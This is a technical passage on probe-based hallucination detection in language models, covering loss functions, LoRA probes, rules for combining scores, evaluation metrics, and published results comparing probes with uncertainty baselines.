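The standard loss for a pointwise probe is binary cross-entropy, the same log loss as in ordinary logistic regression. For a token with label y and score p it is:

BCE(y, p) = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

A positive token with a score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with a score of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. CH-Wang and colleagues add this up over all the tokens of all the responses:

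L = Σ_i BCE(y_i, p_i)

Summing the per-token losses assumes that the labels are independent once the hidden states are known. The probability of a whole sequence of labels is then the product of the probabilities for each token, and its logarithm is a sum. But the labels within a span are copies of one judgement. If the probe gives the tokens "18" and "71" in the year 1871 a score of 0.5 each, independence implies a 50% chance that exactly one of them is labelled hallucinated, which never happens if the annotator always marks the year as a unit.

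Summing the loss over tokens as if their labels were independent doesn't by itself bias the scores. With enough data, minimising the sum still leads to the right probability for each token given its own hidden state, as far as a linear probe can represent it. But the sum overstates the evidence from long spans. A 13-token span counts 13 times as much as a one-token name, although the annotator made one decision about each.

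Long spans often mark relational errors, and their labels tend to be the least precise. Because the token-wise loss counts a span once for each of its tokens, it gives the most weight to the labels that fit their individual tokens worst. Dividing each token's loss by the length of its span would weight all spans equally. Some of the sequence methods instead model how labels follow one another.

### Extra weight inside spans

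Most tokens in a typical answer belong to no annotated span. The probe soon learns to give words like "the" and "was" a low score, but there are so many of them that their small losses can still add up to more than the losses on names and dates. This is another reason for the tenfold weight that Obeso and colleagues give to tokens inside annotated spans. If 100 of a response's 1,000 tokens are in spans, those tokens have a total weight of 1,000 and the other tokens have 900.

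The weight puts more emphasis in training on telling true entities from fabricated ones, which makes the probe somewhat less accurate on ordinary words. It is the same for both kinds of entity, so it doesn't correct any imbalance between them.

With class weights, the scores are no longer probabilities of fabrication. If a given kind of hidden state belongs to a fabricated entity 5% of the time, to a true entity 5% of the time and to background text otherwise, the ideal score without weights is 0.05. With a weight of 10 on entity tokens, it is (10 × 0.05)/(10 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.05 + 0.90), or about 0.26. Anyone using the probe therefore has to choose a threshold on validation data.

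### Scoring a span by its highest token

Obeso and colleagues combine the token-wise loss with a span-max loss, which looks only at the highest-scoring token in each span. Their full formula, with a_i for the weight of token i, is:

L = (1 − ω) Σ_{i in T} a_i BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_{s in S} BCE(y_s, max_{i in s} p_i)

T is the set of all tokens and S is the set of annotated spans. The label y_s is 1 for a fabricated span and 0 for a supported one. a_i is 10 inside a span and 1 outside, and ω, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses.

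In the paper's example, "born in 2002", the annotator has marked the whole phrase as fabricated, but only "02" is wrong. The table assumes that the probe already gives "02" a high score, and it leaves out the weight of 10. Each gradient is the change in the loss per unit increase in a token's pre-sigmoid sum, z_i = w · h_i + b. For binary cross-entropy, this is p_i − y_i. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the score of a token with a negative gradient.

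| | born | in | 20 | 02 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | |
| Token-wise loss | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0.11 | 6.32 |
| Token-wise gradient | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.1 | |
| Span-max loss | – | – | – | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Span-max gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | |

The token-wise loss is high for this nearly ideal output. It pushes the scores for "born" and "in" upwards nine times as hard as the score for "02", even though neither word is false. Under the span-max loss, the phrase changes the probe very little.

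The two losses are closer when the date is correct. With the label 0 and the same four scores, the token-wise loss is 2.74 and the span-max loss is 2.30. The high score on "02" accounts for nearly all of the loss in both cases. To keep the span-max loss low, every token in a supported span must score low, whereas one high score is enough in a fabricated span.

The span-max loss allows the probe to flag an unsupported span by scoring any of its tokens high, whether or not that token is the wrong one, provided that similar tokens don't score high in supported spans. In a relational error, the last token may well be the easiest to classify, since its hidden state can draw on the whole phrase. A high score there would be fine for judging the span but less useful for finding where the error begins.

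The span-max loss applies the probe to each token separately and then takes the maximum of the scores. It is easily confused with max-pooling of hidden states, which takes the largest value in each dimension across all tokens before applying the probe. Tillman and Mossing tried max-pooling on raw hidden states, and it made their probes worse.

Using span-max from the start would train the probe on nearly random tokens, because an untrained probe gives all tokens about the same score. If "born" happens to score highest, the loss raises its score without using "02", which makes "born" more likely to score highest next time. Correct dates of birth will eventually lower the score of "born", but nothing corrects the score of a rare word that appears only in fabricated spans. With a median span of 5 tokens, the loss also leaves out about four-fifths of the annotated tokens at each step.

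For fabricated spans, the span-max loss equals the smallest of the individual token losses. The minimum of several convex functions is generally not convex, so the optimiser can get stuck in a poor solution.

Obeso and colleagues deal with this by raising ω from 0 to 1 during training. The token-wise loss first trains the probe to give every token a reasonable score, and the span-max loss then lets it focus on the most informative token in each span.

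If the code sums the losses exactly as the formula does, most of the change comes very late. At ω = 0.5, the combined loss still pushes "born" upwards about eight times as hard as "02" (4.5 against 0.55), because the weight of 10 applies only to the token-wise part. The two become equal at about ω = 0.99. Averaging each part over its tokens or spans would shift this balance.

Background tokens appear only in the token-wise part of the formula, so they stop contributing to the gradient once ω reaches 1. Their scores can still change, because all tokens share the same w, but the loss no longer penalises the probe for giving a background token such as "was" a score of 0.8. A test that scores only annotated entities would not reveal this problem. It could matter in Obeso and colleagues' demonstration system, where a high score on any token ends the answer.

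How far the scores drift depends on the schedule for ω. If ω rises linearly, it reaches 1 only at the final step, so the background tokens still have some influence until then. A long final phase at ω = 1 would be riskier. Stopping ω at 0.9, or applying the token-wise loss to background tokens throughout, would avoid the problem with little downside.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, uses one probe to find entities and another to score them, which also avoids the issue. The second probe scores only the candidates that the first one finds, so it doesn't need to learn a low score for "was".

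### Probes with several layers

A linear probe can only add up evidence from separate dimensions. It can't, for example, count a feature as evidence for a label when a second feature is present and as evidence against it when the second feature is absent. A multilayer perceptron can do this because it passes the hidden state through several small layers with nonlinear steps in between. It is still pointwise if it takes one token's hidden state at a time.

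*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* trains such a probe with a loss that has several parts:

- Focal loss is cross-entropy with less weight on tokens that the probe already classifies well. In its usual form it multiplies the loss of a positive token by (1 − p)², and that of a negative token by p². A background token with a score of 0.05 then counts for only 0.25% of its normal loss. This deals with the flood of easy tokens without a fixed weight like Obeso and colleagues' 10.
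- A span loss works like span-max but replaces the maximum with a weighted average that favours high-scoring tokens, so every token in the span receives some gradient.
- A sparsity penalty discourages high scores on many tokens at once.
- A KL penalty discourages changes to the language model's own predictions.

Training also ignores the labels of any span containing a token to which the language model assigned a very low probability. This is meant to reduce noise, but it may discard some of the best examples, because a model often assigns low probability to the details it makes up.

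The researchers removed each part of the loss in turn. The AUC fell by 0.37 without the focal loss, 0.06 without the sparsity penalty, 0.02 without the KL penalty and 0.01 without the span loss. The first result is weak evidence for focal loss in particular, because no other part teaches the probe to classify individual tokens, and ordinary cross-entropy might have done nearly as well in its place. Although removing the span loss barely changed the AUC, it lowered recall at 10% false positives by 0.17.

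The evidence that the extra layers help is weak. Every probe's reported AUC matches its accuracy to four decimal places on all four datasets. AUC and accuracy are different quantities, so one column is almost certainly a copy of the other. Recall at a 10% false-positive rate is higher for the multilayer probe than for the linear probe on every dataset, but on LongFact, the main one, it rises only from 0.689 to 0.702. The largest gain is on trivia questions, from 0.17 to 0.69, where the linear probe seems unusually poor. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.76 there, although they scored whole answers rather than tokens.

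It is also unclear whether the language model stayed fixed. According to the description, only the probe's weights change in training, but the justification for the KL penalty refers to LoRA adapters inside the model. If the model were frozen, its predictions would not change and the penalty would always be zero. The reported language-modelling loss is also lower with the multilayer probe than with the linear one, which would be impossible if both used the same frozen model on the same text. The comparison between the two probes may therefore partly measure the effect of the adapters.

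### LoRA probes and the model they change

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) retrains a large network by adjusting relatively few numbers. It leaves each original weight matrix unchanged, adds the product of two thin matrices, and trains only those two matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, two thin matrices of width 16 contain about 131,000 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the original.

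Obeso and colleagues add LoRA matrices to every layer below the probe and train them together with w and b. The formula for the score stays the same, but training now changes the model's hidden states so that a linear probe can more easily separate fabricated entities from real ones. This is also a reason to put the probe late in the network, where more layers below it can be adapted.

The later layers and the model's output depend on the same hidden states, so the model may start to write differently. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues add a second term to the loss:

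L_total = (1 − λ) L_probe + λ L_reg

Two versions of L_reg were compared on Llama-3.1-8B. One is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. The other is the KL divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities are from the original's and is 0 when they are identical. The win rate below is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's on difficult prompts. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

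| Probe | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, model unchanged | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no second term | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, next-token loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, next-token loss, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| LoRA, KL, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL, λ = 0.5 | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

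Training the LoRA probe without a second loss term damages the model, which then loses almost two-thirds of its comparisons with the original and scores more than 7 points lower on MMLU. Adding a KL penalty with λ = 0.5 prevents nearly all of this damage and keeps about 90% of the gain in AUC over the linear probe, so Obeso and colleagues recommend it.

Most of their other LoRA results, however, use the default next-token loss with λ = 0.01, which has a win rate of only 34.4% on Llama-3.1-8B. Their headline AUC of 0.90 for the 70-billion-parameter model also comes from this setting, which probably reduces that model's output quality by a similar amount. The KL penalty lowered the AUC by only 0.004 on the smaller model, so a harmless version of the larger probe would likely score almost as well. But they mostly report detection scores and evidence of harmlessness for different probes.

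The win rate of 52.8% shouldn't be taken as an improvement. Obeso and colleagues give margins of about 2 points, but a KL penalty with λ = 0.9999, which should leave the model almost unchanged, produced a win rate of 46.3%. Results seem to vary between training runs by more than those margins allow. The KL divergence of 0.0046 is a per-token average, so it adds up to roughly 2.3 over a 500-token answer. That is enough for the adapted model to write a noticeably different answer some of the time, even if the answer is just as good.

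Some of the changes might be welcome. When Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA probes with very little regularisation, the adapted models sometimes became more cautious. For example, the original Llama-3.3-70B confidently gave a wrong name when asked who a referee was. The adapted model also gave a wrong name but added that it could not confirm it. This evidence is anecdotal, and the researchers saw the effect only with a probe on the last layer.

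Linear probes, multilayer probes and ensembles across layers all leave the model unchanged if training adjusts only the probe's own weights, whatever the probe's size. Training a LoRA probe also changes the model, which breaks Alain and Bengio's rule that probing must not change the network. Its higher AUC is therefore not evidence that the original model's hidden states separated true entities from false ones that well.

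An operator could keep the output unchanged by generating the text with the original model and running the adapted copy only to score it, but the second forward pass would use most of the computation that the probe saves.

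## From token scores to decisions, and how to measure them

A trained probe turns a 500-token answer into 500 scores. Users usually want something simpler, such as a flag on a doubtful name or a verdict on the whole answer. To turn the scores into a flag or verdict, the builder has to choose a threshold and often a rule for combining scores. These choices can change the error rates as much as retraining the probe would.

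### Rules for combining scores

Flagging a single token takes only a threshold. In the sentence about Marie Curie, a threshold of 0.5 flags "71", with its score of 0.91, and nothing else. A program can then join neighbouring flagged tokens into spans. Judging a whole response, or a span that someone has already marked, also requires a way to turn many scores into one:

- The maximum is the highest score of any token.
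- The mean is the average over all tokens.
- A top-k average uses only the k highest scores, wherever they occur.
- A moving window averages each run of, say, five neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest of those averages.
- An exponential moving average updates a running score at each token, e_i = α p_i + (1 − α) e_(i−1), and keeps its highest value. With α = 0.5, the setting Kramár and colleagues use, the four most recent tokens carry 94% of the weight.

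The table applies these rules to three hypothetical 1,000-token responses in which ordinary tokens score 0.05. One response contains a single harmless token that scores 0.95. Another contains a fabricated five-token phrase, with each token scoring 0.90.

| Rule | Nothing unusual | One stray token | Fabricated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Maximum | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
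| Average of the top 10 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Average of the top 100 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Best five-token window | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Exponential moving average | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The fabrication raises the mean by only 0.004, which ordinary differences between topics could hide. The maximum detects the fabrication but scores the stray token higher. The window best separates the fabrication from the stray token, because it happens to be the same length as the fabricated phrase.

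In a response ten times as long, the fabrication would raise the mean by only 0.0004. The maximum, the window and the average of the top 10 would stay the same, but the extra 9,000 tokens would make stray high scores more likely. If k is instead a fixed share of the tokens, such as the top 1%, the top-k average covers 10 tokens in the shorter response and 100 in the longer one, so it falls from 0.48 to 0.09.

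Windows suit behaviour that continues for several tokens and work less well for errors that occupy a single token. In the Curie sentence, the highest-scoring three-token window contains "18", "71" and the full stop, and averages only 0.50. Averaging over a window doesn't distinguish a wrong digit from a stray score, since both are one high value among low ones.

The maximum is also convenient while the model is still writing. Once a token's score passes the threshold, nothing written later can lower the maximum, so the system can act immediately. A running mean can cross the threshold early in a response and later fall back below it.

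### Very long text

Kramár and colleagues tested several of these rules on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. Each prompt contained either a request for help with a cyberattack or an ordinary coding request, surrounded by code from public repositories. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts and chose every threshold on short prompts. Each prompt has a single label, so the results show how well the probes detect harmful prompts but not how well they locate the harmful passage.

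| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Exponential moving average of linear scores | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention: an average with learned weights | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Maximum, after training with attention | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention within a moving ten-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.34% | 1.17% |

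The attention probes run each hidden state through a small neural network and learn how much weight to give each token. The percentages of missed attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 attacks, in which case the mean probe caught only 2. A 1,000-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes about 0.1% of the average.

Taking the maximum token score prevents the misses but produces many false alarms. The moving window keeps both error rates low, and Kramár and colleagues chose that probe for their further experiments. Training on long prompts worked equally well but took 22 times as much compute.

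These are error rates at one threshold per probe. A mean probe might still rank long attacks above harmless long prompts but score them all below a threshold set on short text. So the validation data should include responses as long as those the detector will monitor.

Some of the maximum-based probes were also unstable. One design adds up the maxima of several learned scoring functions, called heads. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts, compared with 8% for the default number of heads.

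The threshold also depends on how much worse one kind of mistake is than another. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts 10 times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity. They chose these weights because attacks are very rare among real requests.

### Taking the maximum of features instead of scores

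A detector can also combine the tokens before it computes any score. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, turn each hidden state h_i into 256 learned features, keep the highest value of each feature across the response, and apply a linear classifier to those 256 values:

u_i = ReLU(Wᵀh_i), v_j = max_i u_ij, score = sigmoid(w · v)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each feature's maximum may come from a different token, so the score can combine evidence from different parts of the response. The detector produces one score per response and learns from one label per response, so it isn't pointwise.

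Fujikawa and Sato compared it with an otherwise similar network that averages the features, using three language models and four sets of short questions. The maximum did better in all 12 combinations, raising the AUC by 0.015 to 0.021 on average, depending on the model. They also compared it with HaMI, an earlier detector that scores each token and averages the top 10% of the scores. On long factual answers of up to 1,024 tokens, the AUCs were:

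| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo-12B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.748 | 0.669 | 0.720 |
| Average of the top 10% of token scores (HaMI) | 0.818 | 0.716 | 0.783 |
| Mean of each feature | 0.851 | 0.728 | 0.742 |
| Maximum of each feature | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.788 |

Taking the maximum of each feature gives the highest AUC for every model, but on the 70-billion-parameter model its lead over HaMI is only 0.005. The test set for that model contains 75 hallucinated responses, which gives each AUC a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the two methods are effectively tied. For that model, combining ordinary token scores seems to work about as well as combining features.

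The labels for the long answers are weaker than those for the short ones because GPT-5 mini assigned them without a reference answer or web search. The prompt also had a large effect. GPT-5 mini labeled 73% of the 70-billion-parameter model's answers as hallucinations before Fujikawa and Sato added instructions about length and structure, and 15% when the instructions specified about 180 words. They therefore warn against attributing differences between their shorter and longer answers to length alone.

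The learned features are essential. When Fujikawa and Sato instead took the maximum of each raw hidden-state dimension, they got worse results than with the mean in 9 of the 12 short-question comparisons. This matches Tillman and Mossing's result. A high value in one raw dimension may mean little by itself, but training can make a high value in a learned feature evidence of an error.

Fujikawa and Sato also give a mathematical reason for preferring the maximum. Suppose only s of a response's T tokens activate the useful features. Averaging then shrinks the training signal from those tokens by a factor of about T/s, because most of the terms in the average are zero. With 5 useful tokens out of 1,000, the factor is about 200. The proof assumes that the features are exactly zero on the other tokens, which won't be true of real hidden states. The proof also doesn't show that the whole network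 trains faster.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a harmless token has a 0.1% chance of scoring above the threshold, and errors on different tokens are independent. A harmless 1,000-token response then has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of getting at least one false flag.

Real errors are correlated because neighbouring tokens have similar contexts, and this lowers the share of responses with a false flag. If false flags always come in runs of five, the same 0.1% rate gives an average of 0.2 runs per response, and only about 18% of responses contain one. A builder can measure this share directly by counting how many harmless responses get any flag, which is more useful than a per-token rate.

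On very long text, even a tiny per-token error rate produces too many false alarms. The exponential moving average in the Gemini experiments flagged 13.55% of harmless prompts. If false alarms were independent, this would correspond to fewer than one false alarm per 6 million tokens.

The arithmetic is different for entities. On long factual answers, Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probes catch about 70% of fabricated entities at a 10% false positive rate. If 8 of an answer's 40 entities are fabricated, the probe would flag, on average, 5.6 of those 8 and 3.2 of the 32 true ones, so about 64% of its flags would be correct. A reader could look up about 9 entities instead of 40 and find most of the fabricated ones, which seems useful.

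The probe's flags would be less reliable on a more accurate language model. If only 2 of the 40 entities were fabricated, the probe would flag on average 1.4 of them and 3.8 true ones, so about 27% of its flags would be correct. If all 40 were true and the errors were independent, the probe would have a 99% chance of raising at least one false flag. A system that stops at the first flag would therefore need a much stricter threshold, which would also lower recall.

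Obeso and colleagues tested such a system on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Adding the probe raised accuracy on the questions the system still answered. But they report that reducing hallucinations meaningfully currently means losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical.

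A second check can remove some false alarms. Kramár and colleagues accept the probe's classification when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and send the prompts in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. For hallucinations, the second check could be a web search on each flagged entity.

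### Metrics

Token F1 counts each token separately. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that lie in annotated spans, recall is the share of annotated tokens that the probe flags, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Long spans therefore have the most influence, as they do in the token-wise loss. If annotators mark a 13-token phrase and a one-token name as errors, and the probe flags only the phrase, its token recall is 93% even though it missed one of the two errors.

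CH-Wang and colleagues therefore count spans, and give partial credit because their annotators often disagreed about exact boundaries:

recall = (1/|A|) Σ_{s in A} (tokens of s that the probe flags) / (length of s)

precision = (1/|P|) Σ_{t in P} (tokens of t that annotators marked) / (length of t)

A is the set of annotated spans and P is the set of spans the probe predicts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the example with the phrase and the name, recall is now 50%.

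Partial credit doesn't penalise fragmented output. Suppose the annotated span has six tokens and the probe flags the first, third and fifth. These form three predicted spans, all inside the annotated one, so precision is 1. Recall is 3/6, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Flagging the first three tokens as one block would get the same score, although one block is much easier to read than three separate marks.

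Fragments can also hide a large mistake. If a probe makes nine correct one-token predictions and one wrong 50-token prediction, its span precision is 90%, but only 15% of the tokens it flags are correct. Reporting token F1 alongside span F1 would expose the mistake.

Either score needs a baseline. CH-Wang and colleagues include a random guesser whose rate of positive guesses is tuned on validation data. On dialogue, it gets a span F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.81 for the best probe. On restaurant descriptions, the guesser gets 0.13 and the best probe gets 0.56. The probe's score on restaurant descriptions is therefore a much stronger result, even though it is lower. The guesser probably does well on dialogue because annotators often marked whole replies, which makes flagging everything a good strategy.

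Obeso and colleagues report entity AUC. They score each annotated entity by span-max, as in training, and measure how well these scores rank fabricated entities above true ones.

AUC averages over all thresholds, so a detector can have a higher AUC but perform worse at the threshold someone would use. When Obeso and colleagues tested probes for Llama-3.3-70B on competition mathematics, the LoRA probe had an AUC of 0.875 and the linear probe 0.864. But at a 10% false positive rate, the linear probe caught 69% of wrong solutions and the LoRA probe 65%. The test used only 500 problems, so these differences may be noise.

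### Who finds the spans?

A more serious limitation for deployment is that entity AUC doesn't measure scores on background tokens. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, the annotator supplies the spans and the probe only has to rank them. A deployed probe has to find the spans itself in plain text, where high scores on background tokens would produce false flags.

Suppose the answer with 40 entities is 1,000 tokens long and each entity has 5 tokens, which leaves 800 background tokens. If 1% of those pass the threshold and each produces a separate flag, they add 8 flags to the 5.6 correct and 3.2 wrong ones. The share of correct flags drops from 64% to 33%, while entity AUC stays the same. The 1% rate is invented, but the span-max loss does little to keep background scores low late in training, so the builder should measure the real rate.

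A flag on a background token isn't always a mistake, since the annotator may have overlooked a fabricated detail. Checking a random sample of these flags by hand would show how many mark real errors in the text and give an estimate of the errors missing from the labels.

The length of a supplied span can also reveal its label. A longer span has more chances to contain a high score. If each harmless token has an independent 2% chance of passing the threshold, a 5-token span is flagged 10% of the time and a 13-token span 23% of the time. Because long spans often come from relational errors, fabricated spans may be longer on average, which would raise the AUC even if the probe's token scores were unrelated to truth.

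A fairer test would run the probe on unmarked text, join its flagged tokens into spans, and compare those spans with the annotations. It would also report the correct flags, the missed errors, and the number of false flags per 1,000 tokens, including background tokens. Obeso and colleagues' mathematics test comes closer because it scores each solution by the maximum over all its tokens. But it only measures whether the probe can tell right solutions from wrong ones, not whether it can find the faulty step.

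### Checks on what the probe has learned

A high score on any of these metrics can come from something other than the behaviour. Length is the easiest explanation to test. A builder can use the number of tokens in each span as its score and compute the AUC, then do the same with the span's position in the response. If length alone gets 0.70, a probe with 0.75 has learned little else, and the builder should compare spans of equal length. For verdicts on whole responses, the baseline is response length. In mathematics, harder problems probably lead to longer solutions, which are more often wrong and also have more tokens that might score high.

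Another check is to train a classifier on the text alone, with the same labels and the same split. It should read only the prompt and the response up to the current token, because later text would give it information the probe lacks. If it matches the probe, the hidden states have added nothing beyond the text, although the probe may still need less compute. This is most likely where the wording reveals the behaviour, as it may in reward hacking. If the probe does clearly better, the text classifier may just have less world knowledge, so it should be similar in ability to the model being probed.

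A related check is to run the same text through a different language model and train a probe on that model's hidden states. CH-Wang and colleagues did this with responses from Llama-2-13B. Probes on the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions showed no significant difference in detection, even though neither model had written the text. Their probes therefore don't seem to depend on a signal found only in the model that made the mistake.

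Shifting the labels by one token tests how precisely the probe locates the behaviour. The builder moves every label one token later, retrains the probe and compares the results. In the Curie sentence, the label on "71" moves to the full stop. If the shifted probe does better, the evidence is clearer just after the error than at the error itself. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest this could happen because a model might detect an ungrounded statement only once it processes what it has written. Moving the labels one token earlier tests whether the model's activations indicate the error before it writes the token, in which case a system could intervene sooner.

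If shifting the labels by one token in either direction barely changes the results, the probe may be detecting a doubtful passage rather than a particular wrong word. This test is more informative on one-token spans and at the edges of longer ones. In a five-token span, the shift leaves four of the five positive labels in place, so an average over all tokens will hardly change whatever the probe has learned.

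Training a probe on random labels tests how much it can memorise. Hewitt and Liang introduced these control tasks in 2019 for probes that predict grammatical properties such as parts of speech. They gave each word type a random label, so a probe could do well only by memorising each word's label. For hallucinations, a builder could give each distinct entity a random label, so that "Warsaw" might count as fabricated wherever it occurs, then train the usual probe and test it on new responses. An AUC near 0.5 means the probe can't memorise entities well enough to matter. If the AUC reaches 0.80, the result on the real labels may partly reflect a memorised list of names that are usually false, and the builder should test the probe on entities absent from the training data.

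Giving each individual span a random label, regardless of its text, tests for bugs and for leaks between the training and test sets. No probe can predict these labels better than chance on properly separated test data, so an AUC clearly above 0.5 points to one of these problems.

A builder should also test the probe on a whole domain held out of training, for example by training on history and law and testing on medicine, and report both the AUC and the error rates at the original threshold. When CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes on natural news summaries, F1 was 0.75 on natural summaries but 0.17 on summaries with planted errors. Readers can't tell from F1 alone whether the probes ranked the summaries with planted errors badly or their scores had all moved below the threshold. If the AUC stays high in the new domain, a modest number of labelled examples may be enough to reset the threshold.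 If it falls towards 0.5, the probe needs new training data.

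## Detecting hallucinations

Obeso and colleagues tested how well probes detect fabricated names, dates and citations in long answers from five open models. They trained the probes for the two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, on a shared pool of about 25,000 responses. The pool included 8,000 long answers from each main model, 3,000 short trivia answers from the two combined, and 2,000 long answers each from Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B.

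The main test set is 1,000 held-out LongFact prompts. TriviaQA tests short answers. Two other test sets, 1,500 medical prompts from HealthBench and 500 competition problems from MATH, never appear in training.

### Probes against measures of uncertainty

The baselines assume that a model's predictions are less certain when it makes something up. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model gave the token it wrote, and token entropy measures how widely it spread probability over possible next tokens. Both need only the model's output probabilities.

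Semantic entropy compares meanings instead of tokens. To score an entity in a long answer, Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before it, had the model write ten new continuations, and used GPT-4.1 to group the continuations that meant the same thing. If p_c is the share of continuations in group c, the score is:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

If a model continues "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in" with 1867 seven times and 1871 three times, the semantic entropy is 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten continuations agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. A model that writes 1871 every time therefore gets an entropy of 0 even though it is wrong. In long text, correct statements are also likely to get high entropy, because a sentence can often continue in several ways that are all true but mean different things.

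The table shows the AUC of each method:

| Test set | Model | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 8B | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | 70B | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | 8B | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | 70B | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
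| TriviaQA | 8B | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA | 70B | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | 8B | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH | 70B | 0.780 | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On long answers, the linear probe beats every baseline by at least 0.09. For Llama-3.3-70B on LongFact, it detects 64.5% of the fabricated entities at a 10% false positive rate, compared with 72.3% for the LoRA probe and 39.2% for semantic entropy. The annotator supplied the spans, so these figures don't show how well the probes would find fabrications in unmarked text.

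On the 8-billion-parameter model, the linear probe has a lower AUC than an entropy baseline on two datasets. On TriviaQA, token entropy has an AUC of 0.938, compared with 0.918 for the probe. At a 10% false positive rate, token entropy detects 86% of the wrong answers and the probe detects 76%. On MATH, semantic entropy has an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.845 for the probe, a difference well within the noise for 500 problems.

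The choice of trivia questions probably helps the baselines. Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly all five times or incorrectly all five times, so its correct answers are consistent, and semantic entropy measures consistency. Still, someone who only needs to check short answers from a small model could start with token entropy, which requires no labels.

On long text, the probes have the advantage of learning from thousands of labelled examples, which the uncertainty measures don't use. Obeso and colleagues also tried a baseline that can use the labels. They showed the model one sentence from its own answer and asked whether it contained a hallucination. This gave AUCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the model to answer this question improved the results only marginally, and LoRA probes did better on the same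 sentences. So labels alone don't explain the gap, although a better prompt or training format might narrow it.

Probes for the three other models had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.85 on LongFact, or 0.87 to 0.89 with LoRA. Each was trained on only 2,000 long answers from its own model, 8% of the main training pool, so a useful probe may need far fewer annotations than Obeso and colleagues collected. Performance was similar across dates, people, organisations and other common entity types.

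Short answers are much easier to label than long ones, but probes trained only on short trivia answers do worse on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Obeso and colleagues compared the two using linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. On trivia, the probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of the trivia-trained probes. On long answers, the trivia-trained probes were about 0.10 behind, and adding more trivia didn't close the gap. A trivia answer has one marked entity, so these probes probably see few examples of the citations, statistics and side details that a long answer contains.

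### Errors against a source document

CH-Wang and colleagues tested a different kind of hallucination, in which a response departs from a source the model was given. The scores below measure how well a detector identifies responses that contain any hallucination. The probes take a weighted average of hidden states over the response, so they aren't pointwise.

| Detector (F1 on whole responses) | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurant descriptions |
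|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing at a tuned rate | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Average log-probability of the response | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, asked directly | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| FActScore, which checks claims one by one | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| An additional human annotator | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Probe on the best layer | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Probes on all layers combined | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

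The probes beat every other detector, including the human. On dialogue and restaurant descriptions, the automatic baselines are barely better than guessing, so beating them there means little. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also a weak judge by current standards, and a recent model given the source would be a harder comparison.

CH-Wang and colleagues separated hallucinations that contradict the source from those that add something the source doesn't mention. Their probes detected additions more easily than contradictions at every layer. Additions were also 1.8 times as common at the response level, so there were more of them to train the probes on.

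These results depend on training and testing with the same kind of error. CH-Wang and colleagues compared natural hallucinations with planted ones:

| Trained on | Tested on | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
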